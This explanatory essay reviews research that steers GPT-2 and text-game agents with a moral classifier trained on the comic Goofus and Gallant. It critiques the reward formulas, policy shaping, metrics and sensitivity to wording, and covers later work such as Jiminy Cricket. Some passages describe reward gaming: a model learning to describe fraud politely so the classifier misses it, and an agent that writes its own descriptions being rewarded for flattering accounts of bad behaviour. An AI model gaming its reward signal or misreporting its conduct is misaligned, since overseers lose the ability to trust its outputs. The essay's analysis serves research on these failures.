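### Did the English suffer?

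A model can avoid bad behaviour by writing nonsense, so Peng and colleagues also measured perplexity. Tambwekar and colleagues describe perplexity as how "surprised" a model is by the text in a corpus. It comes from the same word losses as before:

perplexity = e^(mean word loss)

The mean loss of 1.61 in the earlier example gives a perplexity of 5, so GPT-2's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely words. A lower perplexity means that the model predicts the text better.

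Perplexity stayed about the same in the three story experiments, so the penalty doesn't seem to have damaged GPT-2's general grasp of English. But a model can predict other people's sentences well and still write the same few safe sentences repeatedly. Later researchers check for this separately. For example, *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) reports perplexity along with a measure of how varied the generated text is and human ratings of its quality.

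### When the reward is also the judge

Peng and colleagues used both automated and human evaluation. The classifier could have rated the new sentences for free, but its ratings would not have been enough on their own, because training had pushed GPT-2 towards sentences the classifier labels as normative, including those it labels wrongly.

Suppose 27 of 100 GPT-2 sentences describe bad behaviour, and the classifier detects 23 of them but misses four that describe fraud in polite language. GPT-2 could learn either to stop writing about bad behaviour or to write about fraud politely. If 18 of its next 100 sentences described fraud politely and the classifier missed them all, it would label none of the 100 non-normative, while people would label 18 that way. Human ratings are therefore much better evidence of success than the classifier's ratings.

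Peng and colleagues compared the classifiers' labels with people's judgements of machine-generated sentences. The labels matched on about 81% to 91% of the sentences (the abstract gives 81% to 90%), somewhat below the classifiers' 88% to 95% accuracy on human-written ones. This is good enough for a useful training signal but less adequate for measuring the result. A classifier that disagrees with people on 9% to 19% of sentences can misjudge the share of non-normative ones by that many points, and the whole improvement on science fiction was nine points. Agreement can also fall as training continues, because GPT-2 no longer writes the kind of sentence on which the researchers measured it.

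Errors in the classifier weaken the training too. Suppose that the classifier that steered GPT-2 had the same error rates as Frazier and colleagues' few-shot Plotto classifier, 45% on normative phrases and 6% on non-normative ones. Then in every 100 Plotto continuations:

| | Penalised | Not penalised |
|---|---|---|
| 73 non-normative sentences | 68 | 5 |
| 27 normative sentences | 12 | 15 |

GPT-2 would have received 80 penalties, 12 of them undeserved, and only 20 sentences would have gone unpenalized. Such a signal consists mostly of penalties and gives the model few examples of acceptable output. The 2020 version of the classifier was somewhat more accurate, but this problem may help explain why more than half of the Plotto output remained non-normative.

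### The same method without the comic

Peng and colleagues repeated the procedure with a toxicity classifier and a sentiment classifier, both unrelated to *Goofus and Gallant*. The method needs only a label for each sentence, so a developer can replace the normative classifier with one for any other property of text. The choice of classifier still matters, since a model steered towards positive sentiment could describe theft in positive terms.

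Perplexity rose by 14% to 19% in the toxicity runs, so a perplexity of 20, for instance, would have become about 23 or 24. This is a moderate loss of quality, and it shows that steering with a classifier can make text worse, even though it hardly did so in the story experiments.

These experiments support the training method more than they support using the comic as training data. To find out what the strip contributes, one would steer one copy of GPT-2 on Plotto with a classifier trained only on the strip, and another copy with a classifier trained only on Plotto labels. Human raters would have to judge both models' output, since each classifier would favour the model it had steered. Steering with the strip-only classifier would also be a real test of a normative prior.

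If each sentence gets a single penalty, GPT-2 would receive the same penalty for "thanked" as for "stole" in "He thanked the nurse and stole her purse". A later paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, instead gives feedback on the parts of a sentence, and reports less toxic output than the other reinforcement learning methods it tested. Its toxicity classifier learned from about 1.56 million comments, over 1,000 times the number of captions in the strip.

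That work also sets a harder test by generating 25 continuations of each prompt and checking whether any is toxic. The steered GPT-2 would do badly on an equivalent test for normativity. If each science fiction continuation had an independent 18% chance of being non-normative, the chance of getting at least one non-normative continuation among 25 would be 1 − 0.82²⁵, or more than 99%. The models have also grown. *StoryAlign* (2026) compares reward models for story generation with 8 billion and 27 billion weights, and the smaller is nearly 70 times the size of the GPT-2 in these experiments.

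## Guiding a reinforcement learning agent with the classifier

In their 2021 paper, Al Nahian and colleagues used their classifier to influence agents that play text games. Unlike Peng and colleagues, they gave it no training beyond *Goofus and Gallant*. Frazier and colleagues had suggested using a classifier this way but had not tested it.

The 2021 paper reports that the classifier turned agents away from violence in one game. In another, it led an agent to help customers, even though doing so meant losing more than half the available task score. It is less clear how much of the change was better behaviour, because the paper's main definition of a "normative" action covers almost anything that isn't part of the task.

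### The agent

A reinforcement learning agent's policy sets the probability of each action in each situation, and training adjusts it to earn more reward. The agents here use an actor-critic method that *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes. One neural network, the actor, sets these probabilities by giving each available action a logit. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. After each action, training compares the outcome with the critic's estimate:

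advantage = R + γ × V(next) − V(now)

R is the reward for the action and V is the critic's estimate. The discount factor, γ, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that γ is 0.9, the reward is 0, and the critic's estimate rises from 1 to 2. The advantage is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. Because this is positive, training makes the action more likely in that situation. A negative advantage would make it less likely.

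The discount also makes agents prefer short routes. With the same γ, a reward of 1 is worth 0.81 if it is two steps away and 0.66 if it is four steps away.

### Commands and the sentences behind them

In a text-based game, text describes the situation and the player types commands such as "go west". *TextWorld* (2018) presents a framework for writing such games by hand or generating them automatically. Al Nahian and colleagues used it to build their own games because they knew of no existing ones that tested whether an agent follows norms. The grid worlds common in AI safety experiments were less able to represent social situations.

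They made the games easy to play. At each step the agent picks from a list of permitted commands, so it never has to compose one. It doesn't have to understand the descriptions either, because it can recognise each situation from the name of the location and the people and objects there. To the agent, "aid" and "stamp" are just two options with different consequences, so any information about manners has to come from the classifier.

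A bare command such as "take" gives a text classifier very little to judge, so the researchers recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Given a setting, a character's role and a command, the workers wrote a sentence describing how the character would carry out the command. For a shopper in a grocery aisle and the command "eat carrot", the paper's sample answer is "He ate the carrot but it was gross."

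Each command received three of these action elaborations, and the software picks one at random whenever it needs a description. The classifier takes only that sentence as input and outputs its two logits, L_norm and L_non-norm. Having strangers write the elaborations kept the researchers from choosing phrases that suited their classifier, but it also made the classifier's output depend partly on which sentence was picked.

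### Three games

In Playground World, the agent belongs to a sports team preparing for a game. It has to collect its gear, put it on, join the team meeting and then go out to the playground. Joining the meeting earns a large reward and the other stages earn small ones. The agent can also help its teammates, pay attention in the meeting or interrupt someone. These actions earn no reward, so an ordinary agent should learn to avoid bad behaviour because it is useless, even without any knowledge of social norms.

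In Superhero World, the agent has to find out about a bank robbery from an informant and then stop it. It can beat the informant and shoot the robbers, or it can do the informant a favour, ask politely and persuade the robbers to surrender. Both routes earn the same rewards, but the violent one is shorter, so its discounted return is higher. The agent fails if it goes to the wrong bank or lets the robbers escape.

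Clerk World is a game set in a small post office with customers, a co-worker and ten scattered forms. The agent earns a small reward for each form it stamps and a larger one for finishing the job. It can also "aid" or "ask" the other people, but each time it does, a randomly chosen form becomes worthless, which represents the working time lost to helping. No command is obviously bad, and the agent has to choose between doing its job well and being kind.

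### Three ways to use the verdict

Al Nahian and colleagues compared an ordinary actor-critic agent with three that used the classifier.

| Agent | What the classifier changes | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| GG-pos | The reward | R × L_norm |
| GG-mix | The reward | R × (L_norm − L_non-norm) |
| GG-shaped | The actor's logit for each command | logit × (L_norm − L_non-norm) |

GG-pos and GG-mix learn from an altered version of the environmental reward, R. GG-shaped learns from the original reward, but the classifier re-weights the agent's options before every choice. Agents trained with a version of the penalty that Peng and colleagues had applied to GPT-2 generally struggled to converge on a stable policy.

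The more obvious approach is to add a normative reward to the environmental one. The 2021 paper says that this sum is hard to tune and that policy shaping, the method behind GG-shaped, balances the two signals better. *Explore, Exploit or Listen* (Lin, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) explains that strong environmental rewards can leave an agent unable to learn from human feedback, while a large amount of feedback can overwhelm the environmental rewards. But none of the three printed formulas adds the two rewards, so the experiments as described don't show that shaping works better than adding.

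### What multiplying the reward can and can't do

When the clerk helps a customer, it earns a reward of zero for that step, and multiplying zero by any classifier score still gives zero. It also loses a later reward by helping. Under the printed formulas, GG-pos and GG-mix therefore have no incentive to help, however positively the elaboration describes it, and a larger multiplier would not change this. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the normative reward was probably too small to make up for the lost task reward, but their formulas give no normative reward for helping.

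A bonus for kind acts would give the agent an incentive to help only if it exceeded the reward lost by helping. If each form is worth 1 and helping forfeits one form, a bonus of 1.5 makes helping worthwhile and a bonus of 0.5 does not. But the larger bonus could also lead the agent to help the same customer repeatedly until the game ends.

Multiplying works better when the agent has two ways to earn the same reward, as in Superhero World. In an invented example, shooting the robbers earns a reward of 1 in two steps, and persuading them earns it in four. Without the classifier, the routes are worth 0.81 and 0.66 after discounting, so the agent shoots. If GG-mix multiplies the reward by 0.5 for shooting and by 2 for persuading, the routes are worth 0.41 and 1.31, so the agent persuades them. This works even if the classifier doesn't label shooting non-normative, as long as persuasion scores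 enough higher to outweigh the two extra steps.

GG-pos also uses only one of the two logits, so it can treat equally confident classifications differently. The logit pairs (2, −1), (5, 2) and (−1, −4) all give a 95% probability of "normative", but GG-pos would double the reward for the first, multiply it by five for the second, and turn it into a penalty for the third. GG-mix avoids this problem by using the gap between the logits, which is 3 in all three cases. It can still penalize innocent work, though. If the classifier labels a sentence about stamping a form non-normative, the clerk loses reward for doing its job.

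### What multiplying the logits does

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced the method in 2013 as a way for people to teach an agent. A teacher labels the agent's actions "right" or "wrong". Most earlier methods converted such labels into rewards, which required someone to decide how many points a "right" was worth. Policy shaping treats them as evidence about which action is best. If C is the probability that a label is correct, and an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action is

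C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

If an action has received three more positive labels than negative ones (Δ = 3), the probability that it is optimal is 98% with a reliable teacher (C = 0.8) but only 65% with a poor one (C = 0.55), so the same labels have much less influence when the teacher is poor. The method multiplies the probabilities from the teacher's labels by those from the agent's own experience and rescales them to add up to 1.

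Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated teacher. When the teacher's labels were frequent and accurate, policy shaping improved learning more than converting the labels into rewards did, about 1.4 times as much in Pac-Man and about four times as much in Frogger.

Unlike the original method, GG-shaped multiplies logits instead of probabilities. Logits are often negative, and the product of two negative logits is positive. The table shows the effect on three commands, using invented values. Its last column shows the original method, which multiplies the actor's probability by the classifier's probability of "normative".

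| Command | Actor's logit | Classifier's gap | New logit | Probability before | Probability with GG-shaped | Probability with the original method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamp a form | 1 | 1 | 1 | 84% | 27% | 85% |
| Aid a customer | −1 | 2 | −2 | 11% | 1% | 14% |
| Insult a customer | −2 | −1 | 2 | 4% | 72% | 2% |

GG-shaped makes the insult the most likely choice, even though the actor and the classifier both disfavour it. Helping has the classifier's strongest approval, but its logit is negative, so doubling it makes helping less likely. The original method raises the probability of helping slightly and lowers that of the insult.

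The outcome can also change if the same constant is added to all the actor's logits, although this doesn't change the actor's own policy. Adding 3 to each logit gives 4, 2 and 1 and leaves the "before" column unchanged, because only the differences between logits matter. But the new logits, after the classifier's adjustment, would be 4, 4 and −1, so the agent would stamp and help about equally often and almost never insult anyone. Whether the classifier's approval encourages or discourages an act thus depends on whether the actor's logit for that act is positive.

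This analysis takes the printed formula literally, and the researchers' code may differ. Reversals like the one for the insult may also have been rare, because the classifier's average scores favoured "normative" for most commands, though a kind act with a negative logit would still be affected.

Al Nahian and colleagues add that scaling the classifier's output adjusts how strongly GG-shaped pursues normative actions. Under the printed formula, however, doubling the output doubles every new logit, which leaves their order unchanged and only makes the agent pick its top choice more consistently. In the original method, raising the classifier's probabilities to a higher power would give them more weight relative to the actor's.

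GG-shaped also has no equivalent of C, although the classifier's zero-shot errors on Plotto and science fiction had already shown that it could not reliably guide an agent.

The classifier also gives a different kind of advice from the simulated teacher in *Policy Shaping*. That teacher labelled the best moves for winning the game, so its advice and the reward encouraged the same behaviour, and the advice mainly saved time. Lin and colleagues, whose method Al Nahian and colleagues cite as policy shaping for a deep neural network, let their agent rely less on advice as it grew more confident. A clerk agent trained that way would stop being polite once it had learned to stamp forms. Advice about norms has to keep its influence after the agent has mastered the task, because it still conflicts with the reward.

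### How the agents behaved

The researchers trained each agent five times in each game and averaged the results. A run lasted 4,000 episodes (complete games) in Playground World, 2,500 in Superhero World and 1,000 in Clerk World.

| Agent | Playground World | Superhero World | Clerk World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Learns that normative actions are unnecessary | Favours the violent route | No helping, highest task score |
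| GG-pos | About 40% normative actions | Almost always peaceful | Almost no helping |
| GG-mix | Some normative actions | Almost always peaceful | Almost no helping |
| GG-shaped | About 40% normative actions | Peaceful more often than not | Much more helping, about 40% of the maximum task score |

In Playground World and Superhero World, every agent learned to earn the maximum task reward. The classifier therefore changed how the agents played without stopping them from finishing the task.

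The Superhero result is the most convincing. The ordinary agent took the violent shortcut, while GG-pos and GG-mix took a longer route that earned no more from the game, as expected from the formulas. The classifier had never trained on a caption about superheroes or bank robbers, so the result shows that a prior learned from a children's comic can influence an agent's behavior in a new setting. The test was narrow, because the researchers had designed the two routes to be clearly different and the classifier only had to rank one above the other.

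GG-shaped was less consistent in the same game. The researchers found that the classifier mislabelled some elaborations of peaceful commands, so GG-shaped ranked the same command high or low depending on which elaboration it received. GG-pos and GG-mix received the same elaborations, but they had an advantage that the paper doesn't discuss: they learn from rewards, so they average over many episodes. If the three elaborations of a peaceful command have gaps of 2, 2 and −1, GG-mix learns from an average multiplier of 1, which may be enough to favour the command every time. GG-shaped applies only the current elaboration's gap, which is wrong a third of the time.

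Policy shaping affects the agent's choices from the first step, before it has learned anything from rewards. Al Nahian and colleagues point out that this is useful when conduct during training matters, for example when an apprentice learns on the job. *Patronus*, a later system for text games, also uses policy shaping, but scores actions on five moral dimensions instead of one.

The Playground result is harder to explain. Helping a teammate there earns no environmental reward, so GG-pos should have had no more reason to help than the ordinary agent. Yet about 40% of its actions counted as normative. Perhaps the code added the normative reward, which would fit the paper's description of agents trained with "two reward signals". Or the randomly varying multiplier may have made the rewards so noisy that the agent never settled on an efficient routine and kept taking pointless actions. The measure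 of normative actions can't rule out this second explanation.

### Did the clerk become kinder or just less focused?

Clerk World is the hardest of the three games, and GG-shaped was the only agent that helped people much. It also earned less task reward, and the researchers conclude that it gave up this reward in order to act well. But both results could also occur if the agent chose its commands more randomly. It would help more often because helping is one of the available commands, and it would earn less task reward.

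GG-shaped could easily have this effect. Suppose that the actor's logits are 4 for stamping and 1 for helping, which gives helping a 5% chance. If the classifier's gap is 0.3 for both commands, the new logits are 1.2 and 0.3, and the chance of helping rises to 29%. The chance rises even though the gap is the same for both commands, because multiplying both logits by 0.3 shrinks the difference between them. Further training could undo some of this if the actor learned to produce larger logits.

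Helping doesn't seem to account for all of the lost score. According to the caption to the graph of normative actions in Clerk World, the decrease in environmental reward late in training did not come from an increase in normative actions. The graph of task scores shows each agent relative to the best score at the same point in training, so some of that decrease could reflect improvement by the other agents.

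The 40% figure doesn't show whether GG-shaped finished the task either. With invented values of 1 for each of the ten forms and 5 for finishing the job, the maximum would be 15, and 40% of that would be 6. A clerk could score 6 by giving up nine of the form rewards to help people and then finishing the job, or by stamping six forms and never finishing. Most people would admire the first clerk more, but the paper doesn't report how often GG-shaped completed the task.

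Shuffling the classifier's labels among the commands would distinguish between the two explanations. If an agent given the shuffled labels helped customers just as often, norms would not explain the extra helping.

### What counted as "normative"

The researchers measured behaviour as a share of the agent's actions:

normative share = n_norm / (n_norm + n_task)

Task actions, counted by n_task, are those needed to complete the game in the fewest steps. In Clerk World these are moving, taking and stamping. The paper defines normative actions, counted by n_norm, as all other permitted actions except those that make the agent fail.

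This measure's clear strength is that it doesn't use the classifier. An agent can't raise its share just by finding sentences that the classifier mislabels, as GPT-2 could have done if its output had been evaluated only by the classifier. But the definition never requires an action to be good. The games' commands include "wait", "look" and "examine", which are harmless and off the shortest path. They also include "annoy teammates" and "make fun of others", which count as normative unless they make the agent fail.

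An agent trained only on the task learns to drop all of these actions, whether kind, idle or rude, because none earns a reward. Almost any interference with its learning would therefore raise its normative share. The next example, again with invented numbers, involves two clerks in a game that lasts at most 50 steps.

| | Task actions | Helping | Waiting | Share, as defined | Share, counting only helping |
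|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk A | 38 | 2 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| Clerk B | 38 | 2 | 10 | 24% | 5% |

Clerk B is almost five times as normative on the paper's definition, but it has helped exactly as many people and then stood around.

Elsewhere the paper seems to use narrower categories. It says the researchers labelled "a subset" of the permitted actions as normative or task-oriented, which could mean they left out idle actions. For Superhero World, it compares normative actions with non-normative ones, so the result there probably reflects the choice between peace and violence. For Clerk World, the text refers to "altruistic" actions, meaning "aid" and "ask", while the graph's caption calls the measured actions normative. If the researchers counted only "aid" and "ask", GG-shaped did approach people more often, though asking a co-worker something isn't necessarily altruistic.

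The choice of definition matters most for the claim, in the discussion of Clerk World, that GG-shaped is "robustly 2-6x more normative" throughout training. Under the broad definition, waiting and looking around could account for the whole increase. Under the narrow one, the increase is in helping or asking, but the agents GG-shaped is compared with did almost none of either. A rise from 2% to 12% of actions, for example, would be sixfold, but the clerk would still spend most of its time on forms.

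The share of helping actions can also rise if the agent helps the same number of times but does less work. A clerk that helps twice and takes 38 task actions has a share of 5%. With only eight task actions, its share would be 20%. GG-shaped earned only 40% of the maximum score, so this could account for part of the difference.

Separate counts of helpful, idle and rude actions per game would remove most of this uncertainty. Human judges would help too. The abstract describes the new policies as "perceived as being more normative", but the experiments don't include human ratings of the agents' actions like those Peng and colleagues collected for GPT-2's sentences.

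## How wording changes the classifier's verdict

The game-playing agents learned about norms only from the classifier's scores for crowd-written descriptions of their actions, so rewording a description could change an agent's behavior even though the command did the same thing in the game. In their 2021 paper, Al Nahian and colleagues published the scores for all 36 commands and tested one agent with three different sets of descriptions.

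### Scores for 36 commands

For each command, the paper gives the classifier's average confidence that the elaborations describe normative behaviour and its average confidence that they describe non-normative behaviour. The last column is the first figure minus the second, so a positive number means "normative" on balance.

| Command | Normative | Non-normative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take off gear | 0.354 | 0.187 | +0.167 |
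| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 | +0.163 |
| Take money | 0.360 | 0.205 | +0.155 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 | +0.127 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 | +0.122 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 | +0.035 |
| Prompt surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 | +0.015 |
| Beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 | −0.024 |
| Go north | 0.274 | 0.310 | −0.036 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 | −0.086 |

Only five of the 36 differences are negative. Four belong to compass moves, and the fifth belongs to "beat informant", the only plainly bad act of the five. Taking off sports gear has the highest score in the list.

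A stricter cut-off would not fix this. The average difference across all 36 commands is +0.073. If a developer treated every command below that average as non-normative, annoying teammates and making fun of others would still pass, while persuading the robbers to surrender would fail.

The order of the scores is more informative than their sign, because an agent mostly has to choose between alternatives. Seven good commands have a natural opposite in the list. The classifier scores helping teammates above annoying them, sharing ideas above interrupting, and questioning the informant above beating him. But it scores ignoring the meeting (+0.130) above paying attention (+0.123), avoiding it (+0.148) above joining it (+0.090), taking money above giving it (+0.081), and shooting the robbers above getting them to surrender. It therefore orders three of the seven pairs correctly, about as many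 as random guessing would. Even in Playground World, which the researchers designed to resemble the comic strip, it orders only two of the four pairs correctly.

The two confidences for a command should add up to 1 if they are the probabilities of two labels, but those for "help teammates" add up to 0.563. The paper calls the scores normalised without explaining how. The scores also fit poorly with the agents' behaviour. Shooting the robbers had a higher average score and was quicker, yet GG-mix almost always took the peaceful route. The agents used the classifier's raw logits, which may rank the commands differently from the published scores.

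### What an average can hide

Each command had three elaborations in each game, and the paper also reports the highest normative and non-normative scores among them. For "prompt surrender", the highest non-normative score is 0.359 and the highest normative score is 0.338. The elaboration that scored 0.359 must therefore have been classified as non-normative, although the command's average is slightly positive.

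The same reasoning applies to seven other commands. Counting "beat informant", whose average is negative, at least nine of the 36 commands had a phrasing that the classifier labeled non-normative. Four of the nine ("go", "look", "allow escape" and "prompt surrender") have positive averages, so it must have labeled at least one other phrasing of each normative, and the label depended on which sentence the software happened to pick.

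The highest non-normative score in the table is 0.471, for a description of going north. No description of shooting the robbers scored above 0.310. If "go north" had only three phrasings, the other two had an average non-normative score of 0.23 ((3 × 0.310 − 0.471) / 2). Their average normative score was at least 0.24, because the normative scores of all three phrasings totaled 0.822 and none was above 0.339. The command's average would then be negative only because of the phrasing that scored 0.471.

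For "go south", by contrast, the same calculation gives the other two phrasings an average non-normative score of 0.33, higher than the best normative score any phrasing received (0.299). The problem extended beyond one sentence, so averaging over more descriptions might not have solved it.

### One agent, three sets of descriptions

To measure the effect of wording, Al Nahian and colleagues also trained GG-mix with each of three sets of paraphrases separately, instead of mixing them at random.

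With two of the three sets of elaborations, the agent in Superhero World learned to act peacefully most of the time. With the third, the classifier labeled some elaborations the opposite way from the researchers, and the agent mixed peaceful and violent actions. The game, its rewards and the classifier were the same each time, so the wording must explain the difference, apart from chance variation between training runs.

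GG-mix performed well when the descriptions varied at random, but a system that always describes an act in the same words would not be protected by that variation.

Al Nahian and colleagues conclude that their own labels generally agree with the crowd workers, based on the majority of elaborations. But the workers only described the actions, and nobody asked them whether the actions were acceptable. The experiment instead shows that the classifier's verdicts mostly matched the researchers' labels on two of the three sets of descriptions. The researchers ran this test in all three games but describe the results only for Superhero World.

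### Unfamiliar words, tone and missing context

Unfamiliar vocabulary is one possible cause. The fine-tuning data included no labeled sentences about superheroes or bank robberies, and exposure to such words in pretraining may not be enough for a confident verdict. This could explain the weak scores for the robbery commands, but not the Playground scores. Teasing and annoying other children are familiar subjects for a comic about manners, yet the classifier scored both as clearly normative.

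Tone may also be a cause. Survey workers had to describe how a character would carry out a command, which encouraged them to add a manner or mood. "He went north to find his friend" and "He stormed off north without a word" (both invented) are equally good answers for "go north". Al Nahian and colleagues observe that workers added some charged terms to ambiguous commands such as "go", "wait" and "look". This may be why a walk north scored worse than a shooting. If so, the classifier may have been right about the sentence, but the sentence was not a fair description of the command.

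Missing context is also a likely cause. The workers knew the setting and the character's role, but the classifier received only what they wrote down. "He took the money" could describe a theft, a payday or a superhero recovering the bank's cash, so the high score for "take money" may be reasonable. Violence by a hero is also hard to judge without context, since shooting a robber who is about to kill a hostage is different from shooting one who has surrendered. Frazier and colleagues warn that this limitation matters especially for agents that learn a sequence of actions.

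Peng and colleagues argue for judging whole sentences instead of separate words, giving the example of someone who quotes toxic speech to condemn it. In "She told him never to call anyone stupid", the word "stupid" is an insult but the sentence describes a rebuke. If a story puts the insult in one sentence and the rebuke in the next, the classifier still judges the insult alone. But giving a model more context also has risks. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that irrelevant pictures and stories could shift language models' moral judgements by over 30%, even in unambiguous scenarios.

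The phrasing experiment shows that the command alone doesn't determine the verdict, but it can't separate the effects of vocabulary, tone and context. Two freely written descriptions can differ in all of these at once, and the paper doesn't print the three sets of descriptions for readers to compare.

A better test would change one thing at a time. Replacing "the robbers" with "the boys who took the money" would test vocabulary, adding "angrily" would test tone, and adding a sentence about a hostage would test context. People would also have to label every version, because the classifier's verdict should stay the same only where theirs does. The test should also vary pronouns, since the researchers used them to replace the boys' names in the captions. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) found that changing only gender and pronouns altered the fairness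 judgements of models from six families.

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested how emotional tone affects moral ratings. They added an emotion to descriptions of everyday conflicts, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy", and asked seven language models to rate the act from 1 to 7. The ratings of Qwen-3-8B, one of the smaller models, rose by an average of 1.21 points with a positive emotion and fell by 1.15 with a negative one. GPT-5.1's ratings rose by 0.12 and fell by 0.24.

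In a separate test, the added emotion led Llama-3.1-8B to rate unreasonable claims above reasonable ones in up to 20% of cases, compared with 3% to 4% for GPT-5.1. Four people who rated 100 of the everyday conflicts gave slightly higher ratings on average with either kind of emotion. Even this test doesn't isolate tone, because an emotion can be relevant information. Remorse, for example, raised the models' ratings, perhaps because it suggests that the person knows they did wrong.

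### Should the description matter?

Al Nahian and colleagues take their results as a reminder that normativity is subjective, and that people can describe a normative act in a way that makes it look non-normative. They have a point, because norms often govern how people do something. For example, someone can return a borrowed book by handing it to its owner or by throwing it at him, but throwing it breaks a norm.

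In the game, however, "go north" moves the agent to the next room regardless of what the worker wrote. If the worker wrote that the character stormed off, that happened only in the description, so an agent that learns to avoid the north door as a result has not become more polite.

The classifier's verdict should be free to change when the conduct described is different, but not when only the wording is. Otherwise, whoever writes the descriptions can change what an agent does without altering its task or its rewards. The risk would be greater if the agent wrote its own descriptions, because training could then reward it for flattering accounts of bad behaviour.

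### Rewording and larger language models

Models far larger than BERT also change their verdicts when the wording changes. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had one language model rewrite 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four other models decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, and could also decline to give a verdict.

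There were three kinds of rewrite. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Persuasive additions were remarks such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way". Changes of viewpoint retold the story in the first or third person without the forum's usual language. The table shows how often each kind of rewrite changed the verdict. The "repeat runs" column gives the share of unedited posts on which three runs of the same model did not all agree.

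| Model | Repeat runs | Surface edits | Persuasive additions | Change of viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits is largely within the models' ordinary inconsistency. This is a little generous. Three runs have several chances to disagree, whereas each rewritten post got one new verdict, which the researchers compared with the model's usual one. If a model wavers between two verdicts, inconsistency alone should change between one-third and two-thirds as many verdicts as the repeat-run figure suggests. That is at most 2.6% for GPT-4.1, well below the 7.3% that changed after surface edits. For DeepSeek V3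 it is up to 8.9%, which could account for all of the changes.

Retelling a post from another viewpoint changes far more verdicts than inconsistency can explain. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts, covering all kinds of rewrite, and judged that every one preserved the central conflict. Some of the verdict changes caused by persuasive additions may be justified, because the additions can contain real evidence. For example, a habit of overreacting is relevant to who is at fault. Yet persuasive additions changed fewer than half as many verdicts as retelling the same events from another viewpoint.

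Verdicts were more stable in clear cases. Verdicts that blamed only the other party changed 8.9% of the time across all rewrites, compared with 50.6% for verdicts that blamed everyone. Of all the changes, 58% reversed whether the narrator was judged to be at fault.

Newer models were more consistent on a much smaller test. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of equivalent scenarios. Each model gave both scenarios the same yes-or-no verdict in at least nine pairs. A yes-or-no verdict has fewer ways to change than a five-way one, and ten pairs are too few to show that a model rarely changes its verdict. A model that changes its verdict on 25% of rewordings would still match on nine or more pairs about a quarter of the time.

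## Later moral classifiers and language models as judges

From late 2021, other groups also used text models to guide agents towards acceptable behaviour, but they trained the models on other collections of judgements instead of the comic and used much larger games. Two of the three systems described here reduced harmful actions with almost no loss of score, while the third lost about half of its points. Large language models have since made it doubtful that agents need separate training in everyday manners, though these models are still poor at inferring unfamiliar norms from others' behaviour.

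### Jiminy Cricket

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test built from 25 text adventures by Infocom, a 1980s games company. Annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of game code and marking events that help or harm someone, rating the severity of each from 1 to 3. Killing a person scores 3, theft 2 and eavesdropping 1. The games have 1,838 locations, compared with 12 in the three games that Al Nahian and colleagues built.

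In the agent, a version of GPT-2 proposes commands and a second network estimates each one's value, Q, from the game's rewards. The moral classifier is RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned it on short everyday scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgements. It reads each command as a sentence beginning with "I" and gives it an immorality score, f. Any command that scores above a cut-off of 0.39 loses 10 points of value:

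Q′ = Q − 10 if f > 0.39; otherwise Q′ = Q

The agent converts these values to probabilities as if they were logits, so losing 10 points divides a command's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In an invented example where stealing a lamp has a value of 3 and leaving it has a value of 1, the agent steals it 88% of the time without the classifier and about 0.03% of the time with it.

This rule avoids two problems of the comic-trained agents. Subtraction always makes a flagged command less likely, whereas GG-shaped's multiplication could make it more likely. The cut-off also leaves unflagged commands unchanged, so a neutral command such as walking north doesn't need to be rated as good to avoid a penalty. When the researchers replaced the cut-off with a penalty proportional to the score, the agent did more harm and completed less of the games.

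The main measure, immorality, adds up the severity of the agent's harmful acts towards others. It fell by 39%, from 3.13 per game to 1.90. The paper's text gives 64%, which is roughly the fall divided by the new figure instead of the old one. The text also reports an improvement in 23 of the 25 games, but the table shows 22. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the total fall, so the benefit in a typical game was smaller than the average.

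The score barely fell, with completion going from 3.68% to 3.64%, but an agent that completes less than 4% of a game has few points to lose. On the routes that human experts took to finish the games, 17.2% of the rewarded actions were immoral. A more capable agent would reach more of those rewards, so a ban on immoral actions could lower its score far more.

The classifier was the weak part, with an AUROC of 72.5% on game commands. This means a randomly chosen immoral command outscored a randomly chosen other command 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers replaced its outputs with the games' annotations, immorality fell to 0.13. Broader training data did not obviously improve transfer. The comic-trained BERT's average success rates of 67% and 69% on unfamiliar fiction would normally imply AUROCs at least that high, but people had agreed on its test sentences,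 and bare game commands are probably harder to judge.

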